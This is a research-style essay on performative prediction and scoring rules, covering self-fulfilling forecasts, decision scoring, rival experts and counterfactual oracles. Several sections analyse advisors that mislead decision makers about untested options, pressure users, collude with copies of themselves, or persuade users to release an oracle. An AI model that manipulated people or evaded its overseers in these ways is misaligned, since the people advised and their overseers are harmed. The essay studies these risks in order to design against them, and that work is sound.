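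For squared error in the example, β and γ are both 2 and the sensitivity is 0.6, so each round should leave 60% of the previous distance from 0.25. The observed distances of 0.15, 0.09, 0.054 and 0.032 match this. If clinicians reacted more strongly, so that the actual chance were 0.4 − *p*, the factor would be exactly 1, and retraining would alternate between 0.4 and 0 without ever reaching the accurate forecast of 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions does not hold.

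"Performative Prediction" also shows that the stable and optimal models lie close together when people respond only weakly. The distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* limits how much the loss can change from one record to another. This bound is loose in the hospital example, where it is 0.6 and the true distance is 0.07. Even so, it shows that an advisor has little to gain from steering if hardly anyone follows its advice.

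### The learning term and the steering term

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk in a way that separates the two routes to a good score. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it, and let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of θ on the data that φ produced. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

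The learning term measures how well the candidate describes the world as it stands. The steering term measures how much the candidate's loss changes because its deployment changes the world, and a negative value means that the change improved its score. With 0.25 as the model in use, the split looks like this:

| Candidate prediction | Actual chance after deployment | Learning term | Steering term | Performative risk |
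|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.318 | 0.209 | 0.192 | −0.015 | 0.177 |

On existing records the exaggerated forecast looks slightly worse than the true one. It wins only after deployment, through its effect on clinicians.

Ordinary retraining minimizes the learning term and ignores the steering term, so it can increase the actual error. When the hospital replaced the prediction of 0.4 with 0.16, the new prediction had an average error of 0.134 on existing records. Once the clinicians relaxed, its actual error was 0.232, worse than the 0.192 of the model it replaced. Retraining changed what people did, but it did not choose the new prediction for that effect.

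The two kinds of training differ by one term in a derivative. If training treats the actual chance *r* as fixed, the slope of the expected error with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *r*), which is zero at 0.25, so training stops there. If training also accounts for the prediction's effect on *r*, the slope gains a second term, (1 − 2*p*) × (−0.6). This term is −0.3 at 0.25, so raising the prediction still lowers the error, and training continues to 0.318.

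Supervised learning on past records leaves out the second part, the prediction's effect on the outcome. Reinforcement learning includes it when the system tries different predictions and the reward depends on what happens after each, because the system then gets credit for outcomes it helped cause. Both methods could use the same log of predictions and outcomes without any record of the clinicians' responses, so hiding those responses from training would change neither calculation. The important difference is whether training holds the outcomes fixed or rewards the system for changing them.

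People can also do this kind of optimization by hand. Suppose a vendor shows a prediction of 0.25 on some wards, 0.30 on others and 0.35 on the rest, then keeps the version with the smallest squared error. The expected errors are 0.1875, 0.178 and 0.1795, so the vendor keeps 0.30, although only 22% of the patients on those wards deteriorate. Nobody intended to exaggerate or recorded what a clinician did. Because the differences in error are small, the vendor would need about 6,500 patients on each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 0.30 and 0.25. That is a lot of patients for one hospital, but a chatbot with millions of users could easily run a test of that size.

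Retraining can settle on a stable model that confirms itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data produced under a stable model give no reason to change it, even if a different model would do better in the world it would create. For example, when the death forecast leads doctors to withdraw treatment, the patients die, the records match the forecast, and retraining doesn't change the model.

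Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a formula for a case of this kind, in which a newspaper's AI predicts the chance of a bank run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Once announced, the prediction matches the actual chance of a run only if it is 10%, 60% or 90%. Retraining gradually moves predictions that start below 60% to 10% and those that start above 60% to 90%, so the eventual chance of a run depends on what the first model happened to predict.

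### When accuracy favors the worse outcome

In the ward example, the exaggerated forecast helped patients only by luck. Suppose the patients are much sicker, so that their actual chance of deteriorating is 0.9 − 0.3*p*. The forecast that comes true is about 0.692, but the one with the lowest squared error is about 0.656, which leads to an actual chance of about 0.703. The error-minimizing model now understates the danger because, above one half, an event becomes easier to predict as it becomes more common. About 11 more patients in every thousand deteriorate than under the forecast that comes true.

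The bank run is a more drastic case. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' formula, forecasting that a run is certain gives the lowest expected squared error, 0.054, because a run then follows 94.6% of the time. The best reassuring forecast has an expected error of about 0.078. A training process that searched for the most accurate forecast would therefore select the one that ruins the bank.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this gap between announcement and belief is normal. Their forecaster knows how the world will respond and is scored by a rule that would make honesty optimal if predictions had no influence. When predictions do have influence, the highest-scoring announcement is almost never the true one, under mild assumptions. For squared error and two outcomes, the misstatement is at most the strength of people's response multiplied by the prediction's distance from one half. In the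 first ward example, this limit is 0.6 × 0.182, or 0.109, which is exactly the distance between 0.318 and 0.209. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10. These simulations used toy worlds, so they are weak evidence of how large a real advisor's errors would be.

Changing the score helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that make the misstatement arbitrarily small. But the penalty for error then has to vary enormously from one probability to another, so a model might put great effort into accuracy near two thirds and almost none near one half. With three or more outcomes, no score of this type can make the misstatement arbitrarily small. Advice that compares several options is also harder to score, because we see only the outcome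 of the option someone chose.

Researchers disagree about whether steering is a defect. Oesterheld and colleagues treat it as a danger and prefer training methods, such as retraining, that lead to true forecasts without favoring one over another. Perdomo, by contrast, argues that a good predictor in a social setting has to steer. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the prediction for predictions up to 0.5, and one point below for anything higher. A forecaster who mixes predictions at and just above 0.5 passes every reasonable test of calibration but has an expected error of 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Predicting 0 or 1 reduces the expected error to 0.01.

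That example supports Perdomo's claim that calibration is too weak a goal, but it is also a good argument against steering by accuracy. Announcing 0 makes the event almost never happen and announcing 1 makes it happen almost every time, yet both get the same score. Training only to minimize error would not favor either announcement, even if the event is a patient's death. Steering makes sense as a goal only if the loss measures how people fare, and the announcement is then a treatment rather than a forecast.

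### How much room there is to steer

Morgenstern had already noticed that a forecast's influence depends on the forecaster's position, and that a monopoly forecaster moves the world more than one of several competitors. Hardt and coauthors turned this into a measure called *performative power*, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define as

$$P = \sup_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u),\, z_f(u))\big]$$

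*U* is the set of people who deal with a firm, and *F* is the set of changes the firm could make to its system. For each person *u*, *z*(*u*) is her current data, and *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) is what her data would have been if the firm had made change *f*. The formula averages the distance between the two over everyone in *U*, then takes the largest average that any change in *F* would produce. Suppose the ward model now announces 0.25, and its vendor could set the announcement anywhere from 0 to 0.5, which could move the actual chance as high as 0.4 or as low as 0.1. If distance is the change in each patient's chance, the vendor's performative power is 0.15.

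Performative power, *P*, limits how much a firm can gain by steering. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the performative risk of a model that fits current data exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most a constant times *P*. A firm with no performative power can therefore improve its score only by learning. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarize, a firm's power is greatest when it has a monopoly, grows when it personalizes its predictions, and shrinks when users have alternatives. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. That last result probably does not apply to a hospital, where a nurse cannot switch to a competing alarm, or to a chatbot that holds years of a user's conversations.

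Knowing an advisor's performative power would help a regulator decide whether the advisor needs blinding, because an advisor with little power has little to gain from steering. But estimating that power requires changing the advice and observing how people respond. An auditor therefore needs the same response data that a blinding policy would withhold from the developer.

### One predictor for several goals

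The tension between describing outcomes and improving them may ease if one model can do both. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes how school districts in the United States predict which students will fail to graduate in order to help them. If the help works, the students graduate and the predictions look wrong. A loss such as (*ŷ* − *y*)², where *ŷ* is the prediction and *y* is 1 if the student graduates and otherwise 0, rewards accurate forecasts, while a loss such as 1 − *y* rewards only graduation.

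Kim and Perdomo propose learning how outcomes depend on predictions first and choosing the goal afterwards. The model takes a person's details *x* and a possible prediction *ŷ*, and estimates the chance of the outcome if people saw that prediction. Given any loss, a simple calculation then picks the *ŷ* with the lowest expected loss. If these choices are nearly optimal for every loss in a large collection, the model is a *performative omnipredictor*. They prove that one exists for any collection of bounded losses, and that it need not be much more complex than the losses and the decision rules it is compared with, even if the true pattern of human response is very complicated.

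For the first ward, the model would contain the line 0.4 − 0.6*ŷ*. If the hospital asks for the lowest squared error, the calculation returns 0.318. If it asks for the fewest deteriorations and allows predictions up to 0.6, the calculation returns 0.6, and the actual chance of deterioration falls to 0.04. The same model serves both goals, but each goal needs a different prediction. Minimizing squared error also steers the outcome, so a hospital that wants the true forecast has to ask for the prediction that equals its own result, 0.25. The advantage of this approach is that someone has to state the goal openly, whereas ordinary optimization leaves it hidden in the loss function, but the model would work equally well for an operator with a worse goal.

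Learning an omnipredictor requires records of the person, the prediction shown and the outcome, but not of whether the advice was followed. However, Kim and Perdomo's algorithm needs predictions assigned at random. Otherwise, the patients with high scores are also the sickest, and the effect of a prediction can't be separated from the reasons for making it. Few hospitals would agree to show doctors random risk scores.

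### What the theory leaves out when the advisor talks

Two recent surveys show that performative prediction has a clear vocabulary but few tested applications to conversational AI systems. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain why the theory has made more progress on stable models than on optimal ones. Researchers can check that a model is stable using only the data it produced, but to check that it is optimal they must know how every alternative would have performed on the data that alternative would have produced. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works, report a dispute between those who want to use performativity for good and those who want to model people's reactions and counteract them. They cite the philosopher Khosrowi, who finds neither view satisfactory because using predictions for good can damage their credibility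 and counteracting their influence can lose real benefits.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing an advisor on a small group can give misleading results. In its example, a navigation company tests new route predictions on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave in ways that confirm the predictions while the wider population behaves in ways that refute them, so the release fails despite a reassuring test. The paper derives limits on how far performance can fall and illustrates them with German labor market records, in a case where predictions of long-term unemployment decide who gets job training. The guarantee weakens as the predictions send more people to training, because changing a population makes it harder to learn about.

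For the navigation company, the guarantee depends on the size of the test group and on uptake, the share of its drivers who changed their route because of the predictions. If the company hid uptake from everyone, including the staff who evaluate the system, it could not work out how much to trust its test.

Three assumptions behind the retraining theorem, and one behind omnipredictors, fail for a chatbot that gives advice:

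- **No memory.** As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the basic theory treats people as if every model were the first they had met. A user who has caught an advisor exaggerating will discount its next warning. Newer versions, including the one that Rodemann and colleagues use, let today's data depend on yesterday's data as well as on the current model, but they still need to assume that the response is regular.
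- **Gentle responses.** The retraining theorem requires that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. One added word, such as "urgent", can decide whether a user goes to the emergency room.
- **A well-shaped loss.** Strong convexity gives the loss a single lowest point. The loss of a large neural network, as a function of its parameters, has no such shape. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey describes work that replaces this condition with one on the predictions themselves, which helps with networks that output a number and less obviously with ones that write paragraphs.
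- **Effects on outcomes only.** The retraining theorem lets a model change people's characteristics as well as their outcomes. For their omnipredictors, however, Kim and Perdomo assume that a prediction affects what happens to a person but not who she is or what she brings to the system. A conversation changes what the user believes, what she asks next and whether she comes back.

These failures undermine the claims that retraining will settle on forecasts that come true and that one model can serve many goals. They affect the account of steering less, because it doesn't depend on a smooth response or a convex loss. Steering requires that a system's replies affect what people do and that training credits each reply with what followed. A chatbot meets both conditions if its training rewards good reports from users a week later.

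## Why advice about options cannot be scored without knowing which option was chosen

When a forecast changes what people do, separate forecasts for each possible action can help. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified Covid example. Officials impose social distancing whenever a forecaster predicts many cases, and distancing always works, so no single forecast of case numbers comes true. But "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do. In general, this works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely by changing which action people choose. If a pessimistic forecast also makes a patient give up her exercises, even separate forecasts for each treatment can change the outcomes they predict.

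Separate forecasts are also useful to a doctor choosing between treatments, who needs to know how the patient would do on each. But the patient gets only one treatment, so nobody can check the forecast for the other.

### Scores that make honesty pay

A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a stated probability against what happened. Squared error, the penalty in the ward example, is a common one. Its expected value is lowest when the reported chance *p* equals the true chance *r*, so the expert does best by reporting what she believes.

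A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that a flat payment of $5 is proper but gives the expert no reason to be accurate. Squared error is strictly proper as long as the forecast has no effect on what happens, because the unavoidable part of the expected penalty, *r*(1 − *r*), is then the same whatever the expert reports. This part matters when her report helps decide which treatment, and therefore which *r*, she is scored on.

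### The treatment nobody tries

Suppose an expert knows that treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and treatment B 10%. A doctor asks for both forecasts, gives the treatment with the higher one, and scores the expert on that treatment alone. If the expert is honest, the doctor gives A, and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the expert reports 5% for A and an honest 10% for B, the doctor gives B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false forecast for A is never scored because nobody receives A. Among 100 patients, about 50 fewer are treated successfully.

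An expert scored on accuracy can gain by steering people toward a worse option if its outcome is easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes intensive-care patients who have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.09 without the care and 0.16 with it. The expert therefore scores best by claiming that extra care would make death even more likely, so that doctors withhold it.

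This problem undermined *decision markets*, an influential proposal that the economist Robin Hanson made in 1999. In these markets, traders forecast the result of each option, and the organizers cancel all bets on options that nobody chose. Chen and colleagues show how a trader could exploit the cancellation. Suppose the market gives a solar investment a 67% chance of profit and a wind investment 40%. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 33% chance. If she says so, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she instead claims that wind can't make a profit, the company picks solar and pays her for correcting the solar forecast.

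In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a decision maker who consults one expert and always takes the option with the best forecast. They considered scoring rules that are *symmetric*, meaning that they ignore which outcomes the decision maker wants. They proved that no such rule can guarantee both that the decision maker picks the best option and that the expert does strictly best by being honest about that option. The theorem does not cover decision makers who sometimes choose at random, scores that favor good outcomes, or panels of experts, and later researchers have tried all three.

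### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty about every option requires the decision maker to give every option some chance of being chosen. To see why, imagine two experts who disagree only about an option that the decision maker will never choose. Any given report earns both of them the same expected score, so the same report is best for both, though it cannot be honest for both. (For a single expert there are technical exceptions, which Chen and colleagues think unlikely to be of practical use.)

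Random choice isn't enough by itself. The scorer also has to divide each score by the probability with which the decision maker chose that option. Suppose the doctor gives the treatment with the higher forecast to 95% of patients and the other to 5%:

| Expert's report | Always the higher forecast | 95/5 choice, plain score | 95/5 choice, score divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% (honest) | 0.24 | 0.233 | 0.33 |
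| A 5%, B 10% | 0.09 | 0.113 | 0.633 |

With plain scores, the lie still benefits the advisor, because the doctor tests it on only one patient in twenty. After the division, those few patients count twenty times as much, so the expected penalty is the same as if the doctor had tested both treatments. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly only if she might grade any question and gives more weight to the ones she rarely grades.

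The proof assumes that experts want the highest average score and have no other stake in the decision. In a market, it also assumes that traders think only about their current forecast, because a trader who can return later may gain by misleading others and then correcting them. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same division to the scores of artificial agents.

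In medicine, keeping the expert honest this way means giving some patients a worse treatment. With the 95/5 split, 50 of every 1,000 patients get B, which works for 5 of them, while A would have worked for 30. Doctors already assign treatments at random in clinical trials, but usually because nobody yet knows which is better. Here they would do it after an expert had told them that one treatment works six times as often as the other. Few doctors would agree, and an expert who expects them to refuse no longer has a reason to be honest. A hospital can more easily randomize whether staff see the advice, as in a holdout, but that doesn't randomize which treatment patients get.

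Making the random choice rarer helps patients but makes the score less reliable. If only 1% of patients get B, the loss falls to 5 successes per 1,000 patients, but scores for B are multiplied by 100. One unexpected success with B would then add 81 points to the penalty of an honest expert who averages 0.33 per patient. Hudson notes that, in general, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

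The doctor could randomize only when the two forecasts are within, say, five percentage points of each other, so that a wrong choice does little harm to patients. But the expert could then report 0% for A, and the doctor would again never test it.

### Paying for good results

Decision makers can avoid choosing at random if they score good outcomes above bad ones. In the treatment example, the doctor could subtract 1 from the expert's penalty whenever the treatment succeeds. An honest expert's expected penalty is then 0.24 − 0.60 = −0.36 if the doctor gives A and 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01 if the doctor gives B. The expert recommends A because its expected penalty is lower. The expert also reports 60% for A, because reporting any other number would add its squared distance from 60% to the expected penalty.

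This rule belongs to a family that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe completely in *Decision Scoring Rules*. In their setting, an expert recommends one option and predicts its result, and the decision maker always follows the recommendation. Every proper rule then amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, which makes him want it to succeed. If the price rises with each share bought, the point at which he stops buying shows how well he expects the project to go. He must never be able to bet against the project, because he could then profit from bad advice.

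Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that such rules can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation and its expected benefit. If a treatment may cure a patient, do nothing or cause a stroke, the expert has no strict reason to state the chance of a stroke correctly. A bonus for getting that chance right would favor treatments whose side effects are easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues get around this by assuming the scorer knows that the expected benefits of any two options differ by more than some minimum. She can then add an accuracy bonus too small to outweigh that gap. But this assumption excludes close decisions, which are often the ones where a doctor most wants advice.

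Hudson objects that these rules require the decision maker to put a value on every outcome, which is very hard in general. Another problem arises when the user can refuse the advice. Suppose a patient is inclined to choose B. Under the rule above, getting her to choose A instead improves the advisor's expected penalty from −0.01 to −0.36, whether the advisor explains the evidence or frightens her. The doctor has removed the advisor's reason to lie about A by giving it a stake in what the patient does.

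Advisors may also have a stake in the decision for other reasons, such as a reward for having their advice taken. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules that compensate such advisors when the decision maker does something they dislike, so that they have no reason to mislead her. However, the model assumes that the decision doesn't affect what is being forecast, so it doesn't apply to most advice about treatment.

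### When the scorer sees the result but not the choice

All of these methods need a record of which option someone took. Suppose a hospital hides that record, and the scorer sees only whether each patient's treatment succeeded. The advisor recommends A with an honest forecast of 60%. Half the patients take A and half take B, which works 10% of the time, so 35% of the treatments succeed. If the scorer assumes that everyone followed the advice, the honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.29, while a forecast of 35% has a lower error of 0.2275. Training on these scores would teach the advisor to understate how well A works.

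It could also reward pressure. An advisor that keeps forecasting 60% can reduce its error from 0.29 to 0.24 by getting every patient to take A. Hiding uptake from the scorer has therefore given this advisor a reason to raise uptake, which is what blinding was supposed to prevent. (An advisor that can also change its forecast does best if nobody takes A, because B's results are easier to predict.)

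The scorer could instead ask for a single forecast of how the patient will do, whatever treatment she gets. That brings back the problem of forecasts that influence their own outcomes, where the report that scores best, called the performative optimum, is almost never honest. Oesterheld and colleagues construct special scores that keep misstatements small, but even these give the expert a preference about what happens. When several forecasts would come true, the expert prefers the highest or the lowest. In their bank-run example, the expert would forecast near 10% or 90%, but never 60%.

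Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs simple rules that discourage it in a model where the user can carry out audits. Another remedy in Oesterheld and colleagues' paper is a prediction market with many small traders. Its forecasts are close to forecasts that come true, because no trader has enough influence to gain much by moving the outcome.

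Someone has to know which option each person took in order to score forecasts about options. The advisor doesn't need this information, because it submits its forecasts before anyone chooses. A hospital could store the forecasts, let the doctor and patient decide, and have a separate office calculate the scores once the results are in. The advisor would not observe which option was chosen while in use, but its training process would receive scores that depend on that choice. If the hospital also hid the choice from the scoring office, it could not use any of the methods for scoring separate forecasts for each option.

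To use the method that divides by probability, the office would also need to know how likely each choice was. That's easy if a computer picks at random, but hard if people decide for themselves. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can estimate those probabilities well enough to keep the score reliable.

Advice about facts that the choice can't change is an exception. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a way to score a recommendation against an outside result whether or not anyone followed it. For example, a blood sample from before treatment can show whether antibiotics were the right recommendation, even if the scorer never learns whether the doctor gave them. A hospital can score a diagnosis while hiding from everyone whether the advice was followed, but it can't do the same for a forecast of what each treatment would achieve.

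### Setting two experts against each other

The expert in the treatment example lies because A's results contain more unavoidable error than B's, 0.24 against 0.09. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating this error from groups of patients on the same treatment and subtracting it. An honest expert would then expect a penalty of zero on either treatment and would gain nothing by steering the doctor toward B. But a lie about A that led the doctor to choose B would still bring no penalty, because nobody would test the forecast for A.

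Hudson subtracts a rival's penalty instead. Two experts forecast the result of each treatment, and the doctor gives the treatment with the most favorable forecast from either expert. Each expert's score depends on how much smaller their penalty is than the other's for that treatment. Unavoidable error affects both penalties equally and cancels out, so neither expert gains from an easier case.

An expert can no longer gain by lying. If one expert reports 5% for A and the other truthfully reports 60%, the doctor gives A, and the liar loses by 0.55², or about 0.30. If both report 5% for A, the doctor gives B and they tie, but either could have won by about 0.30 by telling the truth about A. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If an expert claims 90% for B, the doctor gives B, and that expert loses to an honest rival by 0.64.

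In an *equilibrium*, neither expert can gain by changing only their own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker picks the best option and both experts are honest about it. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scores of this kind can achieve that. The theorem assumes that both experts know the true probabilities and that the decision maker always believes the more favorable forecast. The scores give experts no reason to lie about the rejected options, but no strict reason to be honest about them either.

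With several experts, the decision maker can give them a reason to be honest by choosing partly at random, and she sacrifices less than she would with a single expert. She randomizes only among options she would be willing to try if she knew the truth, so she never has to take a terrible option just to keep them honest. Under further conditions on how she chooses, the experts do strictly best by being honest about every option she randomizes among.

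Descriptions of the options also need enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks about restaurants without saying what he would order. The expert can still influence his choice of dish, and so how much he enjoys the meal. "Give fluids" would be a similarly vague option for the dialysis patient in Nevada, because her safety depended on how much fluid she got. The scorer therefore needs a record of what staff did, and a record that shows only whether they accepted the advice may not be enough.

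### Would copies of one model collude?

The easiest rival to provide for an AI advisor is a copy of itself. Copies know the same things, so they fit Hudson's assumption better than two human experts would. They might also cooperate against the person they advise, but under zero-sum scoring this can't raise their combined score, because whatever one gains the other loses.

That does not guarantee honesty, however. Two copies that tell the same lie both score zero, as they would if both told the truth. Honesty improves an expert's expected score only if the expert treats the rival's forecast as fixed. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes distinguish question-answering systems that consider only what their answers cause from systems that also consider other connections between their answers and the world. A system of the second kind might expect its copy to give whatever answer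 it gives. It would then expect a score of zero for any report and have no reason to prefer the true one.

Training can treat the copy's forecast as fixed even if the model would not. Hudson did this in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained alone became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision maker toward, but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision maker's benefit stopped growing early. When models competed with a copy, accuracy improved on both measures and the benefit kept growing. In a second experiment, which started with models that had already learned to manipulate, competition between two slightly different versions of the same model reduced the manipulation faster than removing the incentive did. This is good evidence that the training method works as intended, but these small networks had no way to reason about their copies.

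Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, tried a related contest with language models, which are more capable of such reasoning. A model proposed tests to help a judge decide which of two programs was better, and the same model then responded to its own proposal as a rival. The model earned a reward for keeping the list short, and a larger one if adding tests changed the judge's decision. Copies that colluded could have agreed on short, useless lists. Of eight models trained this way, six came to propose fewer tests, and the judge became significantly less accurate with only one of them. This is only modest evidence against collusion, because the researchers did not test for it directly and the judge saw tests but no arguments.

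Zero-sum scoring also cancels only the reward for accuracy. If both copies earn something extra whenever a patient follows their advice, both benefit from alarming her. If they exaggerate equally, neither loses in the comparison, unless one copy could gain more by being accurate than it would lose from patients following its advice less often.

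## Predictors that gain nothing from being believed

Zero-sum scores leave an advisor's reward linked to what people do with its advice, but adjust the reward so that the advisor does best by being honest. Two other designs remove this link. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. Consequence-invariant training uses a fixed set of past records and never grades the model on the effects of its released answers.

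An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still change the world because people act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, at least one possible answer would persuade its users to release it, and release brings it the largest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this position would give that answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its reason to manipulate users, but it would also remove any reward for being useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose hiding a small random share of the answers and scoring only those.

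### One question, read or hidden

Suppose a hospital uses a counterfactual oracle on the ward where a high forecast makes clinicians more watchful. Each question goes through these steps:

1. Staff ask for the chance that a patient will deteriorate overnight. They fix in advance how an automatic system will recognize deterioration in the records.
2. The oracle produces a number.
3. A random draw that the oracle cannot predict decides what happens next. With a small probability, say 1%, an *erasure event* occurs.
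4. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the number, and staff care for the patient as they would without a forecast. In the morning the automatic system compares the number with what happened and gives the reward.
5. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down at once. Only then do staff read the number.

In symbols, the reward *R* and the best answer *o*\* are

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o), \qquad o^* = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$$

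Here *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is what happened, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. The factor *I*<sub>*E*</sub> is 1 after an erasure *E* and 0 otherwise. Because an unread answer cannot influence *F*, the oracle maximizes its expected reward by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing by persuading staff to release it, because its episode ends with a reward of zero before they see the message.

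On this ward, the actual chance of deterioration is 0.4 − 0.6*p* when clinicians read a forecast *p*. On the hidden nights it is 0.4 whatever the oracle forecasts, so the expected squared error is 0.24 + (*p* − 0.4)², which is smallest at *p* = 0.4. An exaggerated forecast such as 0.318 no longer scores better than the true one, because the unavoidable 0.24 is now the same for every forecast. The erasure probability scales all expected scores equally, so it doesn't affect which forecast is best.

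Causal influence diagrams show the same thing. In the diagrams in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, the answer can affect the world only when people read it, and it is rewarded only when they don't. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) combines both cases in one diagram, called a *twin network*, where the answer affects the actual world but the reward depends only on a copy of the world in which nobody read the answer.

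Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was erased, the company's profit was a fixed number from 0 to 25. When the public saw the prediction, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would have made 6, it learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true when published.

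The oracle learns only from hidden episodes. At a 1% erasure rate, a thousand training examples take about 100,000 questions, and on about a thousand nights staff go without a forecast that might have helped. Rubi and Johannes call the method expensive and slow, but it has an advantage over training on old records alone. Old records contain no cases where the model's own prediction could have affected the outcome, so training on them doesn't establish how the model will behave in such cases. Erasure training includes them, because the oracle answers each question before the draw that decides whether the answer is hidden.

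The automatic scorer also has to be able to grade the hidden answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure. *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, describes a way to ask which of many research teams to fund. The funder promises that after an erasure it will fund two teams at random for a year and compare them, and asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat its rival. Prose is much harder to grade safely than a number. One entrant in the contest proposed asking for the best posts that a forum would publish, with a machine learning model to judge how close the oracle came, but conceded that the oracle's text might attack that model.

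### A forecast for patients nobody warned about

A forecast of a 40% chance of deterioration is wrong for patients whose clinicians read it, because only 16% of them deteriorate. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, treats this as a basic flaw. Anyone who asks a question expects to read the answer, so an answer calculated as if nobody would read it describes the wrong situation.

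For warnings, though, it may be right to predict what happens when the forecast is hidden. A clinician deciding whether to watch a patient more closely wants to know the risk if she doesn't, and 0.4 is close to that. It isn't exact, because staff still give their usual care on nights when the forecast is hidden. Staff used to seeing forecasts may also take a missing one as reassurance, in which case outcomes on those nights would overstate the danger. The objection is stronger when the forecast itself is the main cause of what follows, as when investors use it to decide whether to back a company.

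An operator can find out which kind of question it is by comparing two forecasts. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version that needs no reward function. The model predicts the next observation from everything before it, and a special message marks the episodes in which nobody saw its prediction. The operator can ask for one forecast with the message and one without. On the ward, the forecast would be 0.40 with the message and 0.25 without it. A large gap means that readers' reactions matter a lot, which is useful for the operator to know even if neither number is what the clinician needs.

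### Rewards that stop when the episode ends

A commenter on *Oracle paper*, a forum post announcing the design, imagined an oracle that answers every question with a message aimed at getting itself released. People read most answers, so someone would eventually obey. The plan benefits the oracle if its reward extends beyond the current question. *Oracle paper* replies that designers write the reward and can make it stop when the episode ends, before anyone has read the answer.

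That determines the reward, but not what a trained network will optimize for. Rubi and Johannes list other policies that would fit the same training data. A model that maximized its total accuracy over all future questions would gain by getting people to ask many easy ones. A model that minimized its total error would gain by discouraging questions. They find it plausible that training produces a model that optimizes only for the current question, but they say no current method can guarantee this or test for it.

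A *consequence-blind* oracle takes no account of its prediction's effects when choosing that prediction. Predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction does not by itself make an oracle consequence-blind. Someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman is answering a question about fiction, but may pick the answer that will impress his friends. In the same way, a model could describe a world in which nobody reads its prediction while choosing its words for their effect in this one.

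Reporting an estimate is simpler than working out which report would earn the most reward, and training on hidden answers doesn't reward the extra calculation. This makes honest reporting more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the argument is only about what training tends to find. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof applies to a system that maximizes exactly the reward they specified, and nobody can yet check whether a large network does that.

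### Two oracles on one ward

Suppose two vendors each install a counterfactual oracle on the ward, with separate random draws. When vendor A's number is hidden, clinicians still see vendor B's, and the chance of deterioration is 0.4 − 0.6 times B's number. Training therefore moves A's number toward that value, and likewise moves B's toward 0.4 − 0.6 times A's. Ignoring the rare nights when both numbers are hidden, the two values are stable only when both are 0.25. Although each vendor has followed the design correctly, both oracles end up giving the forecast that comes true when clinicians read it.

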